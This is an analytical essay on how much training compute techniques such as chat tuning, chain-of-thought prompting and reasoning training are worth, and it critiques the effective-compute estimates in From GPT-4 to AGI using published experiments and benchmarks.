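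A different problem arises if the enhancement helps large models more than small ones, as chain-of-thought usually does. The plain and enhanced curves then aren't parallel, and the CEG depends on where one measures it. Here is an invented example in which each OOM of compute adds 10 points to the plain model and 20 to the enhanced one:

| Training compute | Plain model | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
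| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 40% | 40% |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 50% | 60% |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 60% | 80% |

At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the enhanced model scores 60%. A plain model needs $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach that score, so the CEG is 10 by the survey's definition. The gain can also be measured by how much compute the enhancement saves. The plain model scores 50% at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the enhanced model reaches 50% at about $3 \times 10^{23}$, which is only about 3 times less compute. Both answers are correct, but the first measures the horizontal gap between the curves at the enhanced model's score, and the second measures it at the plain model's score. The two answers would be equal if the curves were parallel. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, they are 100 and 10.

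Davidson and colleagues point out this ambiguity and warn against comparing figures that use different definitions. Other papers do define the CEG as compute saved, including *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. The survey's definition is better suited to a forecast about ever larger models, since the forecaster wants to know how much the enhancement improves a model of a given size. But it also more often requires a guess about a plain model bigger than any that exists.

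Such guesses are sensitive to slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from small training runs to estimate that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Changing the difference in slope between its old and new designs by 25% could lower that estimate to 485 times or raise it to about 36,000 times.

Measuring at a small scale can even give the wrong sign. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at two sizes, with and without various design changes. Some changes helped at both sizes, with a combined CEG of up to 3.5. Others, which the researchers expected to help mainly at large scale, made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Someone who tested these only on the smaller models would have given them a CEG below 1 and perhaps dropped them.

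The multiple also depends on which plain model is used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" Transformers, which use only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage appears to grow by about 63% a year when they are compared with older LSTM networks, but stays at 2x when the same models are compared with ordinary Transformers. A CEG for an agent would similarly depend on whether the agent is compared with a raw base model or with a chatbot that already reasons step by step.

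Using scores that others collected for another purpose causes several other problems. Many of the survey's large plain models were undertrained, meaning that they were trained on too little text for their size. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, whereas the optimum under the Chinchilla scaling laws is around 20. The model would have scored higher if Google had used the same compute to train a smaller one on more text. Its low score makes extra compute look less effective and the enhancement look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for chain-of-thought with models that were probably better trained, it fell to between 1.2 and 2 on every dataset except Aqua, though those datasets also involved less maths.

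In two of the thirteen cases with an estimate, the plain and enhanced models came from different families, so they differed in design and training data as well as in compute. One of these was Orca, a small model that learned from the answers of larger ones and roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was 4 to 24 times Orca's and used the geometric midpoint, about 10, as the CEG in their table.

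Finally, researchers who invent a technique choose which benchmarks to report, and they have an incentive to choose ones on which it does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with a larger model, which the survey needed for its estimates, if it favors the technique. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias by normally keeping the pair of models with the highest CEG when a benchmark offered several. This is reasonable for lower bounds at a single scale, because the highest valid bound is the most informative. But when scores are noisy and models come in several sizes, it also tends to select lucky results.

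### Are many noisy estimates better than one?

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate. They add that researchers can identify the most misleading cases by experiment, such as benchmarks on which more compute doesn't help, and correct or exclude them. They argue that the estimates together show that cheap enhancements can bring improvements that would otherwise require one or two orders of magnitude more training compute.

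The reply works well against random errors. If some guesses about compute are too high and others too low, the typical result will be closer to the truth than most of the individual ones. The survey's main claim is also about how many techniques pass a threshold, and "most are above 5x" hardly changes if one absurdly large estimate becomes even larger. An average would be much more fragile. For example, the mean of 8x and 4,800x is about 2,400x, which doesn't describe either figure well.

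Collecting more estimates doesn't remove errors in the same direction. Undertrained large models, favourable benchmarks and the habit of keeping the highest pair tend to push the CEG up. Using lower bounds pushes it down, since the true value may be much higher, and so does comparing a technique with its best available rival. It's hard to say how far these errors cancel out. The drop in the estimates for chain-of-thought suggests that the upward errors can be large, at least outside maths.

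Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments in which researchers train models from one family with and without the enhancement, divide the compute properly at every size, and choose the benchmarks in advance. Sanderson and colleagues ran similar experiments on changes to the main training run, but only with small models. For a frontier model, an exact answer would require the larger training run that the CEG is supposed to make unnecessary.

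## How much training compute is chat tuning worth?

Chat tuning has the largest multiple in *From GPT-4 to AGI* among those that rest on experiments with language models. Aschenbrenner writes that a small model with RLHF was equivalent to an untuned model more than 100 times larger "in terms of human rater preference". But the same experiment gives a much smaller multiple, or none, on most other measures.

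### The InstructGPT experiment

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, and fine-tuned the models on these answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train each language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

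The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Raters compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of following instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had that prompt.

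This is a solid result about preference. Most of the prompts came from people using an early version of InstructGPT and may have favoured it, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data also had much the same preferences as those who had produced some.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on standard language benchmarks, where the picture is very different. These are some of their scores, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

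| Benchmark | Untuned 1.3B | Untuned 175B | Tuned 1.3B | Tuned 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 52.0 | 64.3 | 45.5 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
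| French to English translation | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

### One experiment, three conversions

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of parameters, about 130, is also the ratio of training compute. (The largest model saw too little text for its size and the smallest saw more than it needed. These two departures from the optimum push the compute-equivalent gain in opposite directions.)

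For rater preference, one would therefore expect a gain of more than 130x. Davidson and colleagues put it above 3,900x, because they count the two stages of tuning separately. On their reading of the win rates, fine-tuning on demonstrations helped more than a 30x increase in size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a further 130x. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. (A footnote to the calculation has 4 × 130 = 520 instead, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.)

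The 3,900x product is less well supported than the essay's "more than 100x", which compares two models that existed. An untuned GPT-3 with 3,900 times the compute of the smallest one would have about 5 trillion parameters if it were trained on the same amount of text, and raters have never evaluated such a model. The survey presents 3,900x as a lower bound, but that holds only if the gain from demonstrations is just as large at scales where nobody measured it.

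Davidson and colleagues get a gain of more than 130x on three benchmarks, because the small tuned model outscored the large untuned one. The benchmarks are TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and two summarisation sets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. The gain on summaries is large mainly because size made so little difference. Going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters raised the untuned model's news score by only 1.4 points, while tuning the small model raised its score by 3.2. The news and Reddit scores are also identical to three decimal places for all twelve models, which must be a copying mistake, so there are probably only two benchmarks here. The TruthfulQA result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt combined examples with an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, the small tuned model and the large untuned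 one tied at 24.2%.

The survey finds no gain on many other benchmarks, which is a little generous because tuning made the models worse on SQuAD, DROP and translation. HellaSwag does fit the description, since the small tuned model scored almost exactly the same as the small untuned one. On DROP, the largest tuned model scored below even the smallest untuned one, so the rule that gives "more than 130x" for TruthfulQA would give "less than 1/130x" here. That can't be a sensible measure of lost ability, because most of the deficit disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The tuned model could probably still read the passages but no longer gave the terse answers that score well.

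### Why preference gives the largest figure

In the main evaluation, contractors chose which answer they preferred, and the training had already optimised for contractors' preferences. The reward model was trained to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning maximised the predicted ranking. Davidson and colleagues call the metric "overly optimistic" for this reason.

The large multiple also reflects how little an untuned model gains from scale on this measure. A bigger base model still only continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story ideas instead. More compute would improve the model's French before it got the model to write the story.

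The survey's numbers support this explanation. By its method, adding the helpful prompt to GPT-3 improved preference more than a 130x increase in size did. That prompt involved no training, and a few examples contain far less knowledge than a model would acquire from 130 times more compute, but they can show the model what kind of text to produce.

Preference is still a reasonable thing to measure. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. By their count, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering, which benchmarks favour because they are easy to mark, made up about 18%. A customer who wants a draft email has good reason to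 care more about raters' preferences than about DROP scores.

### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI later tested more directly whether chat tuning adds ability by giving the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version with RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed a lot in both directions, with AP Chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7% and AP Microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7%, but the changes cancelled out. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

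A difference of 0.3 points implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 1x. *From GPT-4 to AGI* puts the growth in physical compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 1.5 to 2 OOMs, or roughly 30x to 100x. If tuning had added ability worth 100x compute across the board, the tuned model should have outscored its base by roughly as much as a model one generation ahead would. The 100x therefore can't be a general increase in what the model knows or can work out.

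Tuning appears to add more than manners. The exam prompts included worked examples with explanations, so the base model had seen what a good answer looked like. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of asking them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The tuned model also did much better on TruthfulQA, as InstructGPT had, though its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. On METR's agent tasks, where a model has to keep acting on an instruction over many steps, the released GPT-4 scored four times as high as its base model. Skilled prompting can get exam answers out of a base model, but getting it to carry out a job is much harder.

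### Post-training after release

Aschenbrenner offers good evidence that post-training changes more than style. GPT-4's score on MATH rose by about 22 points after its release, which he attributes to better post-training, on the word of John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning for GPT-4. A friendlier tone can't account for the gain, because maths answers are right or wrong.

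The two findings are compatible. The exam comparison used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the later gains came from changes OpenAI made afterwards. "Post-training" covers both, but tuning a model to give answers that people like differs from training it to solve problems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed or whether the base model stayed exactly the same, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

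Open models offer some evidence that post-training can raise measured ability. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter post from Interconnects, reports that the developers of the open model OLMoE raised its average on a set of evaluations from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. The post argues that such gains come mostly from drawing out behaviour already latent in the base model, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling. However, its definition of post-training includes a final round of training on high-quality web text, which most people would call more pretraining. It also warns that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can improve scores on tests of chat preference without a matching improvement on harder tasks.

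### How well do preference rankings track capability?

Aschenbrenner's other evidence is GPT-4's gain of nearly 100 points on the LMSys leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The gain is a clear improvement, but a smaller one than "nearly 100 points" may suggest. Ratings are on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or winning 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

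A single rating can also hide large differences in ability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reduced the scores to eight underlying skills, such as graduate-level reasoning and understanding long documents. Two models with nearly equal Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had very different strengths.

Presentation also affects votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often, even when the analysis controlled for which model wrote them. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The adjusted ranking didn't match outside benchmarks any better than the raw one.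 Perhaps good models also tend to write well-organised answers, so adjusting for style removes some real information about quality.

Developers can also optimize for the leaderboard itself. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found some companies privately testing many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings raises the published number even if all the variants are equally good. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), preference-based evaluations also reward answers that seem helpful and are much weaker tests of whether those answers are correct.

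GPT-4's 100-point gain is thus decent evidence that it became a better chatbot, while the MATH and GPQA scores are better evidence that it became more capable. Neither comes with the scaling curve needed to convert it into a multiple of compute.

### Usefulness and capability in one unit

Similar preference rates can accompany very different changes in ability. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 of the same size at almost the same rate, 71%, but InstructGPT scored higher on some benchmarks and lower on others. The raters and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in ability gains is large.

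"Effective compute" combines capability and usefulness into one quantity. This does little harm for ordinary scaling, because more training compute usually increases both. But chat tuning made the 1.3-billion-parameter model more useful to OpenAI's customers than a model 135 times its size without raising its HellaSwag score, which stayed at 55%, compared with 78% for the larger model. A company could reasonably offer its customers the small tuned model in place of the large untuned one, but a forecaster who wants to know when models will be able to do AI research could not reasonably treat the two as equivalent, because being more polite and following instructions better does not close the 23-point gap.

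Leaving chat tuning out would also be a mistake. Aschenbrenner calls RLHF "the magic of ChatGPT", and a model that responds to requests by writing more requests is useless as a research assistant, however much it knows. But if chat tuning were worth 2 OOMs of effective compute, it should have raised GPT-4's exam scores by a large amount, and OpenAI measured a rise of only 0.3 points.

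## How much training compute is reasoning worth?

Chat tuning left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged, but reasoning before answering can raise a model's score on maths problems by tens of points. The case for equating an unhobbling technique with some amount of training compute is therefore strongest for reasoning. Aschenbrenner's largest conversion, based on the board game Hex, is also for reasoning.

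### Chain-of-thought as a prompt

Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt, and the model imitated the format on a new problem. The model didn't change, but it wrote up to ten times as much text per answer.

Davidson and colleagues used Google's results with its PaLM models to estimate the gain. On GSM8K and MAWPS, two similar sets of grade-school word problems, the 62-billion-parameter model with the prompt beat the plain 540-billion-parameter model, which gives a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9x. The gains on other maths sets were smaller. The largest figure, more than 67x, comes from a toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, where the 8-billion-parameter model with the prompt beat the plain 540-billion one. When the names were longer than those in the examples, the lower bound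 fell to 9x.

The 67x probably reflects the task more than the prompt. A model that must give the joined letters immediately has to do several small operations at once, and extra parameters don't seem to help much with that, which is the flat-curve problem again. The task is easy if the model can write down one letter at a time.

*From GPT-4 to AGI* doesn't cite a source for its figure of more than 10x on maths and reasoning problems, but this is close to the survey's 9x. The survey's recheck with other models, mostly on tasks with less maths, showed a gain of at most 2x, which is 0.3 OOM instead of about 1.

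The gain from chain-of-thought depends heavily on how much maths the tasks involve. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths, and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Even that small difference slightly overstates the benefit, because chain-of-thought uses more compute per answer. A fair comparison would allow the same compute for an alternative, such as combining several direct answers.

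Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9% on GSM8K, while scores on common-sense and reading questions hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of exam-style knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that the written steps helped mainly with carrying it out. A model that wrote the plan and passed it to an ordinary symbolic solver did better still.

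Aschenbrenner's qualifier therefore matters a great deal. About 10x is believable for grade-school calculation with 2022 models, but AI researchers also have to choose what to work on, read papers and interpret odd results. Nobody has shown that the prompt was worth 10x on such tasks, and the evidence on "soft" reasoning suggests it was worth much less.

### When the prompt stopped mattering

A technique's CEG depends on what the plain model does without it, and plain models have changed. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three fairly small models from 2024 on GSM8K. These are the scores with only the problem as a prompt, and with "Let's think step by step" added:

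| Model | Problem only | With "step by step" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (general-purpose) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 (general-purpose, stronger at reasoning) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |
| Mathstral (tuned for maths) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |

With the original method, which uses worked examples written by people, Mathstral scored at most 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with no help. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model because it has to copy an unfamiliar style while solving the problem.

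Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared worked examples with a bare instruction to reason step by step. The examples still helped older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B, but not strong ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little or no difference for the largest Qwen2.5, so the model was probably ignoring most of their content. Cheng and colleagues also found that popular grading software marked some correct answers wrong because it took the last number in an answer as the result, even when the model had put the result in a box, as instructed. Worked examples seemed to improve reasoning partly because they taught the model a format that the software could read, so a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) calculated from that improvement would partly measure formatting.

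*Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI's guide for customers on prompting its reasoning models, similarly calls the instruction to think step by step "unnecessary" and warns that it sometimes makes results worse.

Chain-of-thought is still useful, but developers now train models to do it unprompted, so the gain comes from training instead of the prompt. The "more than 10x" figure is relative to a model that answers without reasoning first, and a forecaster who starts from a current model has already counted that gain.

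### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model with reasoning training. OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward the chains of thought that worked. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how much more training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to score as well as o1.

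By the sigmoid method described earlier, reasoning was worth about a 9x increase in training compute on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI repeated the estimate on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, with several versions of o1 and with o3, a later reasoning model.

The choice of pairs involves some guesswork. OpenAI hasn't said which base model it used for o3, and Epoch AI notes that it may have been GPT-4.1, in which case part of the measured gain comes from a better base model. For Anthropic, Epoch assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had called the newer model an upgraded version of the older one, which makes this plausible but doesn't confirm it. Other developers had released too few suitable models, or disclosed too little about them, for an estimate.

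The results ranged from 1x (no gain) to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. In OOMs, that is 0 to 2, centred on 1. The high end is about equal to the growth in physical compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some of this spread comes from the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. The effect of the task also varied by developer, with OpenAI's models gaining more on Mock AIME than on MATH and Anthropic's gaining more on MATH.

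Still, 10x would be a large gain for so little added compute. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of the original training run, and that the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The fit probably understates the gain.

The gain from reasoning was also broader than the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark where it had results for both, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and a creative writing test.

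This seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues, who found almost no benefit outside maths and logic. The results may differ partly because training teaches more useful habits than a one-line prompt can draw out. The choice of tests probably matters too. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so a collection of benchmarks will make reasoning training look more general than it is. Epoch AI raises this problem and concludes that most tasks probably benefit somewhat, with maths and programming benefiting most.

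The estimate would be hard to repeat on today's models. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), every frontier model now reasons. Users can often turn the thinking down or off, but the model has still been trained to reason, so it isn't the plain model that the definition of the CEG requires.

### Training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in two ways. It has had extra training, and it writes much more before it answers. Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate them, because the same model runs with and without "extended thinking". The total gain is a product:

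$$\text{CEG}_{\text{total}} = \text{CEG}_{\text{training}} \times \text{CEG}_{\text{thinking}}$$

The gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking is the training factor, and dividing the total gain by it gives the thinking factor. The two factors were roughly equal in OOMs. If the total is 10x, each is about 3x, or half an OOM.

However, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. The "training" half therefore includes some longer thinking, along with anything else Anthropic changed between the versions.

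Comparing models at the same answer length removes that overlap, and by that measure most of the gain comes from longer thinking. For one early reasoning model, the training noticeably raised the score at a fixed length. It also let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and the extra length raised the score much more.

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 point the same way. They plot its score on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, against each kind of compute. About 100 times more reinforcement learning took the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while about 100 times more test-time compute took it from roughly 20% to 80%. In odds, reinforcement learning multiplied the chance of success by about 4 and longer thinking multiplied it by 16. At those rates, the same improvement takes twice as many OOMs of reinforcement learning as of test-time compute.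 (The comparison concerns further increases in each, and the labs started from so little reinforcement learning that the first few OOMs were cheap.)

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the contributions of training and longer thinking aren't really separable. A mid-2024 model given millions of tokens would have wandered off the subject, so longer thinking was worth very little without the training. But if the trained model has to answer briefly, most of the benefit disappears. The share of the gain credited to each therefore depends on which one the analyst adds first.

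The split between training and longer thinking affects cost. A lab pays for training once and can then use the better model for every customer, but it pays for longer thinking with every answer. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best scores, a company running a million copies of it as researchers needs roughly 30 times as many chips as it would for a million short-answer models. An equal gain from pretraining would also raise the running cost, because the model would be bigger, but the increase would usually be smaller.

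### From a board game to language models

Aschenbrenner's conversion of 4 OOMs of test-time compute into about 3 OOMs of pretraining comes from experiments with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search, to train about 200 systems to play Hex. The network suggests promising moves, and the search follows them several moves ahead, with more search using more test-time compute.

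Jones was mainly interested in how the compute needed for good play grows with the size of the board. He added the trade-off between training and test-time compute as a small extra, at another researcher's suggestion. The rate of 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute per OOM of training comes from games on a 9×9 board, where the relationship was a straight line on log scales until the system was looking at only one position.

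*From GPT-4 to AGI* uses this rate in reverse, to convert test-time compute into training compute, and extends it beyond the range Jones tested. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 OOMs, which at his rate would replace about 2.3 OOMs of training. The essay's 4 OOMs extend to about 20 times his largest search. He also found that each system's performance follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows, so a small network eventually stops improving much however long it searches.

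There is also a problem with units. Jones measures compute as arithmetic, whereas the essay counts tokens. These are roughly proportional for a single model, but a bigger model does more arithmetic per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 3.3 OOMs more training compute has about 45 times as many parameters. If it may do only as much arithmetic per answer as the original model, it can write a few tokens where the original wrote hundreds. That is an unfair handicap. Suppose instead that it writes as many tokens as the original. To match a model with $x$ more OOMs of training, the small model now needs $1.2x$ OOMs to make up for the training and another $0.5x$ because the bigger model's tokens cost more:

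$$1.2x + 0.5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 2.4$$

So even if language models behaved exactly like Hex players, going from hundreds of tokens to millions would be worth about 2.4 OOMs rather than 3.3.

Language models may not behave like Hex players. In Jones's toy explanation of his results, each player draws random numbers, more of them if it has more compute, and the highest number wins. This explanation suits a game because the rules determine who has won, so the search can recognise a good line of play. A model that drafts ten research plans has no such rule for picking the best one, and without a reliable check, drafting more plans may not lead it to a better choice.

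### What language models show about the trade

Several estimates now exist of how much test-time compute it takes to replace training compute in language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who studied techniques such as repeated sampling and search. They expected each technique to save around 1 OOM of training compute, with a lot of variation between techniques and tasks. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each OOM of training compute saved required 1 to 2 OOMs of test-time compute.

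MIRI also compares models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the second number is about 14 times the first, which is about 1.2 OOMs.

Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a worse rate. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs more. If the total gain was 10x, extended thinking contributed the equivalent of about half an OOM of training compute. Under that assumption, each OOM of training compute required 2 to 2.6 OOMs of tokens.

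| Evidence | Test-time OOMs per OOM of training | Value of 4 OOMs, if the rate held |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex, in arithmetic | 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs |
| The same, in tokens | 1.7 | 2.4 OOMs |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, several techniques | 1–2 | 2–4 OOMs |
| MIRI, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 1.2 | 3.5 OOMs |
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in tokens | 2–2.6 | 1.5–2 OOMs |

The essay's 3 OOMs falls inside this spread, so the rate Aschenbrenner borrowed from a board game was a decent guess. His assumption that the rate holds for 4 OOMs is weaker. The GPQA comparison covers only one OOM of training compute, and MIRI says the trade has limits. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rule, each technique gives only about 1 OOM in total, and they found that the range of worthwhile trades grew with scale for some techniques and shrank for others. To get 3 OOMs, a lab would have to combine several techniques whose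 gains don't overlap, or find one that keeps working over a much wider range. Reasoning training may be such a technique, but a CEG centred on 10x doesn't establish that.

### Where extra thinking stops helping

Extra test-time compute replaces less training compute as problems get harder for the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger on the MATH benchmark, holding total compute equal. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped little, and pretraining was the better use of compute.

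With simple repeated sampling, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, it needs about a million attempts and some way to recognise the success. If it never succeeds, no amount of sampling is equivalent to a better model. Longer chains of thought are more flexible than independent attempts because the model can notice an error and build on partial progress, but it still has to get some of the steps right.

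For many factual questions, the answer isn't something that a model can work out. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes from tests of reasoning models that longer thinking doesn't reliably help on tasks that depend on knowledge. Turning thinking on at all was a different matter. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, where a question requires combining several facts. Thinking for a moment may help a model recall or connect what it knows, but thinking for an hour won't tell it the date of a battle that was never in its training data. (For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose with thinking, but so did the number of invented answers.)

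Thinking sometimes makes results worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters of a text, such as finding the longest string in a list. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop to variation added by the written reasoning, which does more harm than good on tasks the model can already do nearly every time. Reasoning isn't always a handicap there, since a reasoning-trained model from DeepSeek scored above 99% on two of the same tasks. Wei et al. also cite evidence that models trained to reason on general tasks get worse at financial problems. Where reasoning lowers performance, the CEG would be below 1.

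On maths and science, more thinking still pays in late 2026. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, for about 2.5 times as many tokens, according to Wei et al. On the 2026 AIME problems, its average answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. That is about 2 OOMs above the "hundreds" from which Aschenbrenner started, or half of the 4 he hoped for. His table equates it with half a workday of human thought. (Agents working on long tasks can use many more tokens, but they do so with tools and feedback as well as reasoning.)

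Benchmarks like these can't confirm the full conversion because the model's score is already too close to the maximum. The score rose about 23 points per OOM of tokens and has fewer than 24 points left to gain, so a straight-line trend would reach 100% after about one more OOM. In practice the curve will flatten before then, which could mean that longer thinking has stopped helping or only that the tests have too few hard questions.

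### Latent ability or new ability?

"Unhobbling" implies that the ability was there all along, and *From GPT-4 to AGI* says these techniques unlock "latent capabilities". But Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that long reasoning "will require a new kind of training", because the internet contains very few records of somebody's complete train of thought over a month of work. He also gives reinforcement learning a far more creative role when he discusses the shortage of training data. AlphaGo first imitated human Go players and then became superhuman by playing against itself, and he says that finding an equivalent for language models is the key to surpassing human intelligence. So he expects the same kind of training both to release existing abilities and to create new ones.

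One can test this by giving the base model many attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, and after reasoning training it solves the problem half the time. The base model could already solve the problem, though very unreliably, and with 256 attempts it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. With only one attempt each, the scores are 0.5% and 50%, which makes the training seem to have created the ability. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts "pass@k".

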